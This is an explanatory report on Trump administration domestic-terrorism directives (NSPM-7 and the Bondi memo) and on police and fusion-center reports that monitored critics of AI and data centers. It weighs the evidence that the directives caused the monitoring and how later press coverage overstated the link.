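# Trump administration domestic-extremism directives and the surveillance of AI critics

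## What is the dispute about?

In May 2026, WIRED published findings from more than 1,000 pages of police and federal intelligence reports on opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) and data centers. WIRED tied the reports to a directive President Donald Trump had signed eight months earlier, National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). In it, Trump named "anti-capitalism" among the common threads behind political violence and ordered a national strategy to investigate and disrupt those responsible. The memorandum does not mention AI or data centers. The dispute is over whether it nonetheless explains why analysts came to treat AI critics as a possible threat, or whether analysts were reacting to real attacks and threats, as they might have under any president.

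The reports were controversial partly because of the range of people they covered. According to Gizmodo's summary of WIRED's account, they included both the alleged leader of a group linked to several killings and residents who attended town halls and budget meetings.

The directives at issue are NSPM-7 and two later documents. On December 4, 2025, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, issued the Bondi memo, which told prosecutors and federal agents how to carry out NSPM-7. On May 6, 2026, the White House published a counterterrorism strategy, presented by Trump's adviser Sebastian Gorka, that lists violent left-wing extremists as one of three main threats. But several of the reports came from state and city offices that the president does not command, so the claim of cause and effect depends in part on how those offices work with the federal government.

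### The agencies and how they share intelligence

The FBI leads most domestic terrorism investigations and does much of this work through Joint Terrorism Task Forces (JTTFs), in which federal, state and local officers serve under FBI leadership. The New York field office developed the model in the 1980s, and every field office adopted it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to an FBI podcast. The Navy's criminal investigators, for example, have agents and analysts on 22 of the task forces, according to NCIS's *Joint Terrorism Task Force*, and a National JTTF oversees the network. Trump put this network in charge of the NSPM-7 strategy.

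The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has its own intelligence arm, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. It is the only US intelligence agency required by law to deliver intelligence to state and local partners and to develop intelligence from them, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Counterterrorism Subcommittee Advances Bipartisan Legislation Refocusing DHS's Office of Intelligence & Analysis* (2026). Its work overlaps with the FBI's. Democrats fault it for overstepping its domestic surveillance powers, especially during the racial justice protests of 2020, while Republicans accuse it of partisanship and of being slow to help local police.

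The DHS intelligence office has also been shrinking. In 2025 the administration proposed to cut it from about 1,000 workers to 275, then paused that plan and shrank the office more gradually, to about 500 by the end of the year, according to Defense One's *White House aims to fold DHS' main intel arm into secretary's office* (2026). The administration's 2027 budget would merge what remains into the secretary's office, if Congress agrees. These cuts are some evidence against the claim that Washington is building up its links to local police in order to watch AI critics, but they don't refute it, since the president gave the lead to the FBI's task forces and not to the DHS office.

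About 80 fusion centers link federal agencies with local police. States and localities run them, while DHS supplies money, staff and access to federal intelligence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has long criticized them, says they began as counterterrorism hubs and soon took on any crime or hazard. It also accuses them of a long record of flawed analysis and of monitoring people engaged in lawful speech and protest. With a remit that broad, a fusion center analyst can write about a heated zoning fight without a presidential memorandum.

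Some large cities have their own intelligence units. A report by the New York police department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau used the label "anti-tech violent extremism" for violence driven by hostility to technology. Philadelphia police run a fusion center, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the center's officials monitored social media criticism of data centers and wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" the facilities. The agencies use "domestic violent extremist" to mean someone in the United States who pursues political or social ends through unlawful violence without foreign direction.

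A report like Philadelphia's can reach federal agencies. It may start with an analyst reading public posts, or with a suspicious activity report, which records behavior that an officer or a member of the public thinks may be linked to terrorism or other crime. The analyst writes it up for local police and other partners. DHS and NACCHO's *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security* (2026), a guide for public health officials, describes how DHS intelligence officers based in the fusion centers can then work with local analysts to turn raw information into reports that meet federal standards, and pass them to federal agencies. The same officers share federal intelligence with state and local readers. Some centers also share material through the Homeland Security Information Network, a DHS platform. The FBI has its own connection through the local officers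 who serve on its task forces.

Similar wording in reports from several states is weak evidence of a federal order, because information flows both ways between federal and local agencies and analysts read one another's work. A phrase from one city can appear in another city's reports within days. Evidence of federal influence would have to be more specific, such as a request, a grant condition or a federal bulletin that a local report cites.

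Trump addressed NSPM-7 to four cabinet members and not to any governor or police chief, but he allowed the Joint Terrorism Task Forces to ask other law enforcement agencies for operational help. He also told the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to develop grants for detecting and preventing domestic terrorism. Bondi called on the FBI, together with state and local partners, to compile a list of groups "engaged in acts that may constitute domestic terrorism," according to Bloomberg Law's *Bondi Orders FBI Extremism Intelligence Review with Antifa Focus* (2025).

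### What domestic terrorism means in law

Federal law defines domestic terrorism in 18 U.S.C. 2331(5). Conduct must meet three conditions:

- It involves acts dangerous to human life that violate federal or state criminal law.
- It appears intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect the conduct of government by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.
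- It occurs primarily within the territory of the United States.

An angry speech against a data center at a council meeting does not meet the first condition. Setting fire to an occupied data center to force a county to abandon the project would probably meet all three.

Even then, the prosecutor could not charge the arsonist with "domestic terrorism." No federal criminal provision expressly prohibits it, according to *Domestic Terrorism* (Berris and Foster, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion* describes the definition as a "potential descriptor" for a range of criminal acts. Prosecutors charge the underlying crime instead. Most of the crimes that Trump listed as priorities in NSPM-7 are ordinary ones, such as arson, assault on federal officers, conspiracy, money laundering and racketeering, though he also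 listed the federal offenses of funding or otherwise facilitating terrorism. The terrorism label has much of its effect earlier, when agencies decide which cases deserve attention, which team takes them and where grant money goes, so a dispute about intelligence reports can matter even when nobody faces a charge.

The secretary of state can designate a foreign group as a terrorist organization, which makes it a crime to give that group material support. No statute gives the president a similar power over a purely domestic group. The government "lacks a process for publicly designating domestic terrorist organizations," according to a 2017 Congressional Research Service study quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Domestic Terrorism*. So when Trump issued an order against antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement, in September 2025, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Presidential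 Memorandum Signals Expanded Use of Counterterrorism Tools* (2025) as "purporting to designate" a domestic terrorist organization. Three days after the order, in NSPM-7, Trump invited the attorney general to recommend other groups for the same designation but did not specify any legal consequence of receiving it.

Under a 2003 provision of the tax code, however, a president can identify an organization in an executive order as supporting or engaging in terrorism, and the organization then immediately loses its tax exemption. It cannot contest the designation in proceedings over its federal taxes, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups*. Executive Watch's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* (2026) called the provision untested. The penalty is financial, not criminal, but it could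 ruin a nonprofit that depends on donations. By early November 2026, officials had been drafting such an order for months but had not finished it, according to The New Republic's *Trump Plans to Accuse Nonprofits of Having Terrorist Ties*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. It was not clear which groups the order would name.

### Federal support for AI and public opposition to data centers

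The administration has backed AI since its first week. In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, that made American dominance in AI national policy. In July 2025 he signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which sped up federal permits for large data centers and opened federal land to them. In a third order, in December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

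In June 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and adapt commercial systems for their missions, while keeping those systems controllable, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On his social network, Truth Social, he also accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, as reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The federal government promotes the AI industry, buys from it and runs the agencies that judge which of its opponents are dangerous. Much of the suspicion about the intelligence reports comes from this combination of roles.

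Opposition to local AI data centers is a majority view. Between March 2 and 18, 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Of all respondents, 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. The margin of error was 4 points. Fewer respondents, 53%, opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

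Majorities of Republicans (63%), independents (74%) and Democrats (75%) also said they were somewhat or strongly opposed to a local data center, although Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed (56% against 39%). The reasons are mostly local and practical. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in a follow-up web survey in April, half of opponents mentioned the centers' heavy use of resources such as water and energy. About one in five raised local quality of life, and a similar share raised costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

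Other pollsters found lower figures but the same direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19 and found 61% opposed to new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. The gap between that 49% and Gallup's 71% in the same season suggests that the level depends on the question. Gallup offered no neutral answer, which may explain part of the gap. At either level, opposition to a data center is far too common to be much use, by itself, as a sign that someone might turn violent.

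### Timeline

- **September 22, 2025:** Trump signs the order against antifa.
- **September 25, 2025:** Trump signs NSPM-7, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.
- **December 4, 2025:** Bondi issues her memo on carrying out NSPM-7 and gives the FBI 30 days to report on groups and ways to disrupt them.
- **March 2–18, 2026:** Gallup asks about local data centers for the first time.
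- **May 6, 2026:** The White House publishes its counterterrorism strategy.
- **May 26, 2026:** News outlets cover WIRED's findings, by the dates in the OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents.
- **June 2, 2026:** The Philadelphia Inquirer reports on the city police's monitoring of data center critics.
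- **June 2026:** Trump signs the memorandum on AI in national security.
- **November 6, 2026:** The Wall Street Journal reports on the draft order against nonprofits. On the same day Trump names Stephen Miller, the chief architect of NSPM-7, as White House chief of staff.
- **November 2026:** The New York Times reports that tax investigators on an NSPM-7 task force have worked on at least four criminal investigations, according to FIRE's *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech*, an article by a free-speech group.

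## What did the press report in May 2026?

On May 26, 2026, WIRED published Daniel Boguslaw's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows*, which Ars Technica republished. Reason, a libertarian magazine that has also run his work, describes Boguslaw as a freelance investigative reporter who covers national security and domestic surveillance. The New American's *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads* quotes him as writing that unpublished DHS, FBI and fusion center reports he had obtained showed "a national shift" toward surveilling a "new and worryingly broad category of people and activities."

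In a podcast interview, Unruly Subjects' *How Trump and Tech Elites Are Branding AI Resistance as Terrorism*, he said more bluntly that federal agencies were coming to see ordinary Americans who are unhappy with AI, or with a data center in their community, as a potential security threat. The passages other outlets quoted from the documents support a narrower claim. In most of them, analysts wrote about violence that hostility to AI might lead to, or about attacks on data centers. But some fusion centers also tracked lawful meetings and protests, and one list of suspicious behavior included photography.

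Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* reports that the FBI said it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and crimes within its remit, and declined to comment further. DHS and the New York police bureau that produced the best-known document did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions.

### What the documents contain

The collection includes FBI and DHS papers, but the documents that these outlets attribute to a specific author come from a city police department, two regional centers and a private contractor. The White House commands none of them, which matters for any claim about its involvement.

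Reporters most often quoted the report by the New York police department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. Its analysts predicted that over the next five years a "chaotic atmosphere" resulting from AI might lead to big protests, and that these could "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity," especially in cities the size of New York. The forecast is hedged and contains no instructions for officers, but it treats mass protest as a possible stage on the way to extremist violence. For that reason, Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that such reports belong to a long tradition of mistaking protest for a precursor to violence.

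Boguslaw could not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public FBI or DHS guide to domestic extremism, and he took it to be a new category. Its absence from these guides can also count against his larger argument. If the federal government had ordered local police to watch for anti-tech extremists, one might expect the term to appear in federal guidance, though the agencies could be using it in unreleased documents.

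The New York analysts also highlighted the arrest and trial of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizians, a small group with extreme views about AI and alleged ties to several killings. Boguslaw told Unruly Subjects that the group "checks a lot of the boxes" for officials looking for terrorists, because it had guns, an ideology and something like a cell structure. In his view, officials then extrapolated from this handful of people to residents worried about their water and their electricity bills, though the forecast itself names no group.

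Analysts at a fusion center in western Pennsylvania warned that American data centers might be targeted by state-sponsored entities, criminal groups and extremists, including environmental extremists and "homegrown violent extremists," the agencies' term for people in the United States inspired by foreign terrorist groups. A longer quotation in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* shows that the analysts also worried about cryptocurrency mining and about front companies gaining access to American data. This is a fairly ordinary infrastructure warning that analysts could have written without any local opposition to data centers. Of these groups, only the environmental extremists bear much resemblance to AI critics.

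The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center serves the area with the world's largest concentration of data centers. Its analysts warned that "anti-government, anti-authority violent extremists" influenced by conspiracy theories might target the data centers and might carry out surveillance or "pre-operational planning" around technology sites, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*.

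Of the documents described, the Virginia report comes closest to telling police what to do, because it lists activities to regard as suspicious. The New American, quoting WIRED, gives five:

- "expressed/implied threat"
- "observation/surveillance"
- "photography"
- "testing/probing of security"
- "attempted intrusion"

An officer using this list would report a man cutting through a fence at night, but could also report a resident who photographs the diesel generators to show them at a county hearing. The headings closely match those in the federal standard for suspicious activity reports, which police have used since the late 2000s, so the Virginia analysts probably borrowed them rather than devising them for critics of data centers. That makes the list weaker evidence of a new policy, though the resident could still be reported under it.

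In the passages quoted, only the New York analysts used the new label. The Pennsylvania and Virginia analysts relied on categories that federal agencies had used for years. All three reports concern AI or the buildings that house it, but the analysts agreed much less about who the dangerous people are.

The reports about public events best support Boguslaw's alarm. Gizmodo reported that several fusion centers monitored town halls and budget committee meetings where residents came to complain about data centers. Analysts also recorded several "Tesla Takedown" protests, which were directed at Elon Musk's role in the government, and a "Break Up With Tech Rager." The sponsor of the second event, Eject Elbit, campaigns against investment in the Israeli weapons manufacturer Elbit, according to the WIRED passage quoted by Spill. The Tesla protests had little to do with AI, so the 1,000 pages evidently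 cover hostility to technology companies more broadly and only partly concern AI critics.

Computing noted reports of arrests at meetings about data centers in several states, including California and New Jersey. In one case mentioned by Tom's Hardware, police arrested a person who had spoken a few seconds over the time limit. Keeping order at crowded meetings is an ordinary job for local police, but it does not explain why an intelligence center with a counterterrorism mission should follow budget hearings.

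Some of the material came from SITE, a private company with law enforcement customers. In January 2025, SITE circulated bulletins about a "neo-Luddite" server on the chat platform Discord, where one user had allegedly called for attacks on technology executives and power plants. SITE also flagged a video by More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, about the effects of a Meta data center on its neighbors in Georgia. Boguslaw wrote that nothing in the video advocated violence. SITE's founder, Rita Katz, told him that even "trolling remarks have an informative value" when they reveal the mood of communities linked to real-world harm, and that SITE had seen a "notable spike" in online threats to sabotage data centers. Her argument is a reasonable defense of the Discord bulletins, but it is hard to see how it justifies flagging a piece of journalism.

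Two days after the WIRED story, Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* described another document that Boguslaw had supplied. The intelligence bureau of the US Capitol Police, which protects Congress, had produced it in April 2026 and sent it to police organizations and fusion centers across the country. The bureau wrote it to inform officers about threats and attacks "likely linked to grievances concerning data centers," apparently prompted by a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center. The document quoted violent social media posts, noted that they were not actionable threats, and stated that the Capitol Police were not investigating any threat to a member of Congress motivated by data centers.

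Klippenstein saw the note as spying on public opposition. He had a point about its reach, because the Capitol Police gave a full page to threats against OpenAI head Sam Altman, whom they have no duty to protect, and went back to 2021 for a plot to bomb a data center in Virginia. But they also told readers plainly that they had found no threat to Congress, which someone trying to exaggerate the danger would not do. The Capitol Police answer to Congress, so NSPM-7 did not bind them.

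At least some of the monitoring began before Trump signed any directive on the subject. The SITE bulletins predate NSPM-7, which is dated September 25, 2025, by eight months. Some of the reports on Tesla protests may predate it too, since the protests began in early 2025 and Musk left the government that May, although demonstrations continued afterwards. Gizmodo, Tom's Hardware and The New American give no dates for the New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia reports. The New York report must be later than February 2025, when police arrested LaSota, but it could still predate the memorandum by up to seven months.

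### Leaked or released?

Outlets disagreed about how Boguslaw got the papers. Tom's Hardware and Attack of the Fanboy called them leaked. The Debrief attributed the story to Freedom of Information Act requests and other data. WIRED wrote that it had "obtained" unpublished reports, which is consistent with either account.

The host of Unruly Subjects asked Boguslaw how he finds such material, but Boguslaw did not settle the matter. He mentioned "confidential sources" once, while talking about corporations' access to federal agencies. The host later praised him for gathering documents "slowly, painstakingly, expensively," which sounds like paying for records requests, but those were the host's words.

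404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*, published in August 2026, described fusion center bulletins about opponents of Flock, a company that makes license plate cameras. The reporters had filed a public records request with a single fusion center, in New Mexico, and received documents that originated in Florida, Wisconsin, Colorado and New Jersey. Many were marked "Law Enforcement Sensitive," so a restrictive marking does not prove that a document was leaked.

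The Capitol Police note is harder to explain this way, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress or its police. But the Capitol Police had sent the note to fusion centers, and a state records request might have turned up a copy there. Boguslaw most likely used both records requests and sources, though he has not said so.

Neither route gives reason to doubt that the documents are genuine. The FBI did not dispute them in its statement, and Boguslaw published screenshots of some of them in his newsletter the following week. It is harder to tell how representative they are, because a source chooses what to hand over and a records request returns whatever matches its search terms. A reporter can get 1,000 pages on one subject without learning whether it took up a large or a tiny share of the analysts' time.

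The broad remit of fusion centers can also include trivial incidents. Boguslaw told Unruly Subjects about a report, circulated to DHS, on children who had used water bottles to pretend to urinate on a school sign. Since even a prank like this can be reported to DHS, a report on a data center meeting is weak evidence that anyone in Washington had asked for one.

### The passage about NSPM-7

Boguslaw connected the documents to the president in a short passage. He described NSPM-7 as directing the Justice Department to target people with "anti-American," "anti-Christian" and "anti-capitalism" beliefs. He wrote that the focus on anti-technology extremism was new and "adds an unreported category to already public designations," and noted the administration's heavy investment in AI and data centers. The journalist Chris Hedges seems to have based his introduction to an October 2026 interview with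 Boguslaw on this passage. In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, Hedges said the surveillance "follows on the heels of" the memorandum and cited Gorka's list of three main threats.

The two White House documents and Gorka's list are matters of record. The WIRED story appeared eight months after NSPM-7, but some of the monitoring it describes took place before the memorandum. The 2026 counterterrorism strategy can explain even less of the monitoring, because the White House published it only 20 days before the article appeared.

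The remaining claims are inferences. Saying that the new label "adds" a category to the administration's designations assumes that it belongs on the administration's list, but the only analysts known to have used it worked for the New York police. None of the passages quoted from the documents mentions NSPM-7. The New American also attributes to WIRED the stronger claim that the memorandum leads to criminalizing "speech and assembly" that challenges White House ideology. The documents described in the coverage record no charge against anyone for criticizing AI.

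The public radio program On Point's *Who's a 'domestic terrorist' in Donald Trump's America?* described NSPM-7 as a directive against beliefs on April 30, much as Boguslaw did almost four weeks later. The argument that NSPM-7 could reach AI critics depends heavily on that description. If the government may pursue people for anti-capitalist beliefs, the argument goes, it could easily pursue people who object to the business plans of the largest technology companies.

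In interviews, Boguslaw described more causes, many of them unrelated to Trump. He told Unruly Subjects that he began looking for the documents after noticing nonprofit researchers publicly discussing "anti-technology extremism," because people in government take their cues from such researchers. He pointed out that fusion centers had operated under Bush, Obama and Biden. He also argued that companies can communicate directly with the agencies through information-sharing networks, and cited the investor Kevin O'Leary, who had said publicly that opponents of his planned Utah data center were a Chinese front and that he had told federal law enforcement this.

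Boguslaw cited NSPM-7 as the clearest example of a wider trend. He said its main effect was fear, since he expected courts to throw out many of the cases it might produce. He told Hedges the memorandum was a response to the killing of Charlie Kirk. He clearly thinks the directives make things worse for AI critics, but he did not claim in either interview that they had created the monitoring.

### How the claim changed in later coverage

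Other outlets began summarizing the story the same day, and many of them claimed more than the original had. Da Costa's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism*, published on the website Gadget Review, made the strongest claims. Its headline attributes to the FBI a view that appears in none of the quoted documents. The New York analysts had written about violent extremism, and they do not work for the FBI. The article also stated that fusion centers were monitoring grassroots groups across 42 states. That number seems to come from Data Center Watch, a research project that WIRED cited for its count of local opposition groups. The project had found groups organizing in 42 states, but that does not show how many of them the police were watching.

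A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, described a collection of reports as "a coordinated effort" by the FBI, the DHS intelligence office and roughly 80 fusion centers. The coverage attributes reports on data centers to only a few of those fusion centers, and sharing reports is very different from following a common plan.

Hedges changed the claim about what caused the administration's focus on anti-technology extremism, calling it "a direct response to widespread protests" over data centers. He also attributed the focus to the White House, which he said was "targeting" left-wing extremists who oppose the AI industry. In its sentence about a new focus, WIRED had not identified who chose it. When Hedges suggested that officials meant anyone on the left, Boguslaw answered that it went beyond that and expected right-wing populists to be caught up as well.

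Smaller errors skewed the story in the same direction. The Debrief wrote that federal law enforcement agencies had expressed concern, but then quoted the New York police report. Computing dated the White House order to scrutinize anti-capitalist and anti-Christian movements to "earlier this year," although Trump had signed NSPM-7 the previous September. The error makes the order and the reports look closer together than they were. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) presented photographing a data center as a way to identify "adversarial actors," which appears to combine the Virginia list with a phrase from the Pennsylvania report.

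The story could also reinforce the fears it described. The OECD monitor of AI incidents classed a version published by Crypto Briefing as an AI hazard because the new threat category and the protests indicated a credible risk of unrest and violence. The monitor thus counted the police's prediction of trouble as evidence of that risk.

Some outlets did not overstate the case. Gizmodo wrote that NSPM-7 and the Gorka strategy set the stage for police to treat some anti-AI organizing as a threat, without saying whether either had caused police to do so. The Intercept (2026) described the WIRED documents as notices from local intelligence agencies, and on June 1 it reported on a similar bulletin from Philadelphia.

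Outlets on the left and right both took up the story, for different reasons. Hedges and Unruly Subjects described it as part of a history of surveillance that runs from the civil rights movement to Muslim Americans after September 11. The New American, a magazine of the John Birch Society, called data centers the backbone of an "emerging digital prison" and accused Washington of serving Big Tech at the expense of rural communities. Conservatives did not all agree. PJ Media's *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'* (2026) described the bipartisan opposition to AI as troubling. The columnist in The Blaze called it disgraceful for police to silence Americans on behalf of Big Tech, and wanted them to focus instead on jihadist networks, attacks on immigration agents and left-wing violence, priorities close to what Trump had asked for in NSPM-7.

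## Do the directives tell the government to pursue people for their beliefs?

In NSPM-7, Trump ordered investigations of crimes and of the people who recruit and pay for them. He did not order the Justice Department to pursue people for holding a belief, although WIRED described the memorandum that way. But he also told the attorney general to identify the motivations that violent groups share, so that agents could find such groups before they attack. That instruction can make a belief a reason to look into someone. Bondi reduced this risk in some parts of her memo and increased it in others.

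Trump issued the antifa order three days before NSPM-7. He directed agencies to investigate, disrupt and dismantle "all illegal operations" by antifa or anyone claiming to act for it, according to *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism*, a White House fact sheet issued with NSPM-7. The order targets illegal activity, but antifa is a loose movement, and an agent deciding whether someone belongs to it may have little to go on except what that person says and believes. In NSPM-7, Trump kept the focus on anti-fascism and added a longer list of views.

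### From motive to warning sign in NSPM-7

In section 1 of the White House memorandum, Trump wrote that the "common threads animating this violent conduct" included anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity. He also listed support for overthrowing the government, extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility toward people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. He defined none of these terms. Still, he presented these beliefs as motives for violence, and WIRED's description left out the violence. Some politicians also left it out. *Trump's Directive on 'Organized Political Violence' Could Lead to Increased Surveillance* (Kennard, 2025) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, as writing that NSPM-7 meant investigating "any organization" with anti-capitalist or anti-American views.

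Trump also asserted that the violence "does not emerge organically" and results from organized campaigns. Kennard pointed out that authorities had released no evidence that the people accused of the recent shootings Trump cited had conspired with others or had help from any organization. If those attackers acted alone, agents ordered to find an organization behind them will be tempted to look among people who merely share the attackers' views.

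The orders are in section 2, and most of them concern conduct. The task forces must investigate "potential Federal crimes" of recruiting or radicalizing people for political violence, as well as the funders, officers and employees of organizations that sponsor or aid the main offenders. The Treasury must trace the money, and the tax commissioner must make sure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence "directly or indirectly." In section 3, Trump allowed the attorney general to recommend a group for designation only if its members are engaged in activities that meet the legal definition of domestic terrorism, though he did not say how many members must be involved. In section 5 he required officials to carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law," but he did not mention the First Amendment anywhere in it.

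Beliefs come back in section 2(h), where Trump told the attorney general what guidance to write. The path from a motive to a means of choosing whom to investigate has four steps:

1. In section 1, Trump states that "common recurrent motivations and indicia" unite the violence, and he lists the beliefs. Indicia are signs.
2. In section 2(h), he orders guidance that identifies any "behaviors, fact patterns, recurrent motivations, or other indicia" common to the organizations that coordinate such acts. The wording is so close to section 1 that the list there is an obvious place to look for the answer.
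3. He gives the purpose of the guidance, which is "to direct efforts to identify and prevent potential violent activity." Agents are therefore meant to use it on groups that may not have done anything violent yet.
4. An agent looking for such a group has no crime to start from, so she starts from the signs. If anti-capitalism is one of them, a group's anti-capitalism becomes a reason to look at it.

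The last step is the problem because it turns a statement about violent groups into a prediction about groups with certain beliefs. Suppose a country has ten violent groups, nine of them anti-capitalist, and 3,000 peaceful anti-capitalist groups. Violent groups there do tend to be anti-capitalist, but an agent who picks anti-capitalist groups to examine will pick a peaceful one more than 99 times in 100.

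Section 2(h) does not require the attorney general to take that path. Trump's wording lists behaviors and fact patterns before motivations, and an attorney general could comply with guidance that covers stockpiling weapons or scouting a target and never mentions politics. Trump also asked for signs common to organizations that coordinate the violence, a much smaller set than those that hold the views. How far section 2(h) turns belief into grounds for suspicion depends mainly on the guidance that followed.

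Agents may be more likely to pursue peaceful activists through minor offenses than through their beliefs alone. In section 2(h), Trump listed the "politically motivated terrorist acts" that the guidance had to make a priority, and he included trespass and civil disorder along with assault and threats. The statutory definition of domestic terrorism requires a danger to human life, which trespass and civil disorder need not involve. Protesters who sit down in front of a bulldozer are trespassing, and if they also argue that big corporations have too much power, an agent could match them to both an act and a motive in the memorandum. In section 2(k), Trump also told agents to question people engaged in "political violence or lawlessness" about who organized and paid for it, so a sit-in could lead to questions about the group behind it.

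### How Bondi carried out the order

Bondi's memo, *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7* (Department of Justice, 2025), turned Trump's instructions into tasks with deadlines. The law firm Arnold & Porter called it an "aggressive operational blueprint" in a client alert, *DOJ Issues Sweeping New Domestic Terrorism Directive* (2025).

Bondi repeated Trump's list of views and extended it to opposition to law and immigration enforcement and to "extreme views in favor of mass migration and open borders." But the people she described "use violence or the threat of violence" to advance these agendas, and she told the task forces to prioritize "such conduct." A peaceful anti-capitalist does not meet that condition. Even Truthout, a left-wing news site that treats the directives as an attack on progressives, acknowledged the condition. Elsewhere in the memo, Bondi used the looser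 phrase "a willingness to use violence," which describes a state of mind that an agent would have to infer, quite possibly from speech.

In a footnote, Bondi wrote that the government does not collect information on Americans "solely for the purpose of monitoring activities protected by the First Amendment." She added that agents may not open an investigation based solely on such activities. The word "solely" allows agents to consider beliefs along with other facts. The FBI's operations guide already had a similar limit, ruling out ideology only as the sole reason for a case. To open an assessment, the lowest level of FBI inquiry, an agent needs an authorized purpose but no factual basis for suspecting a crime.

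Bondi seems to have answered section 2(h) in a part of the memo headed "Common Characteristics of Domestic Terrorists and Organizations." The main characteristic she gave was an ideology rather than a behavior, an "anti-fascist platform" whose followers justify violence against whatever they consider fascist. Her description is narrower than Trump's list because it specifies the justification of violence and omits anti-capitalism. Some of her evidence also came from cases of serious violence, including the ambush of immigration agents in July 2025 and the slogans on the bullet casings in the Kirk case.

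Other evidence in the same passage was closer to ordinary politics. Bondi wrote that calls to dox immigration agents, meaning to publish their personal details, appear in "opinion pieces calling the Trump Administration fascist." As support, she cited an article in The Independent whose headline is about Democrats calling for agents to unmask and for their identities to be released. That is a policy proposal, though people can reasonably think it dangerous, and Bondi used it in an account of what domestic terrorists have in common.

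She was more careful than Trump about minor offenses. Her examples of domestic terrorism do not include trespass, and she wrote "violent civil disorder" where he had written "civil disorder." She also warned prosecutors that appeals courts had found parts of the federal Anti-Riot Act unconstitutional. But her list of charges to consider runs from seditious conspiracy down to picketing meant to obstruct the courts and disruption on federal property.

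Her instructions for gathering information differ in how closely they are tied to violence. In two of them, the test is what people did. First, the FBI must compile a list of groups whose acts "may constitute domestic terrorism" and report on its work every 30 days. "May constitute" is a lower bar than the one Trump set for designation in section 3, which requires members' activities to meet the definition. A lower bar is normal for an early list of leads, but it means a group can be listed before anyone has established that it did anything. Second, the FBI must investigate matters from the past five years that involved potential acts of domestic terrorism, including attacks on nonprofits and the possible unlawful targeting of Supreme Court justices at their homes.

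The review of old files has no such test. Bondi gave every federal law enforcement agency 14 days to search its records for "Antifa and Antifa-related intelligence and information" and send the results to the FBI. A file might be antifa-related because it describes an arson plot or because an informant attended a reading group, and she did not tell agencies to exclude files of the second kind. Her footnote on the First Amendment applies here too, at least in principle, but this instruction comes closer than any other in the memo to gathering information by belief and association. Bondi added that law enforcement would take further steps in these closed investigations in appropriate circumstances.

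Bondi tied the rewards more tightly to crime. The FBI is to pay cash for information that leads to the identification and arrest of leaders of domestic terrorist organizations that conspire to commit federal offenses. She also wanted the FBI to publicize its tip line and update a channel through which "witnesses and citizen journalists" can send photos and video. She asked for reports of violence, threats and domestic terrorism, but tips are easier to abuse than rewards because the sender decides what fits those categories, and an agent then has to deal with the tip.

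The most detailed criticism of the memo came from Thomas Brzozowski, who had been the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism for ten years. In *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* (2025), he argued that Bondi had built a standing program against "one broad ideological camp" while keeping the usual disclaimers. He called the footnote on the First Amendment technically accurate but did not think it would change much. He wrote that agents respond to what headquarters measures, funds and asks about, and that headquarters was now asking about antifa. An office could keep working on white supremacist violence, but it would need antifa tips and reports to show at its next review.

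Some details in Brzozowski's account don't match Bondi's memo. He wrote that she had told components to list antifa-aligned entities on the basis of "ideological indicia" and had told analysts to identify "nodes" and "cells," but none of these phrases is in the memo. She ordered a list of groups whose acts may amount to domestic terrorism, and the tip line he called a dedicated antifa line is for domestic terrorism in general. These errors make the memo look more explicitly ideological than it is.

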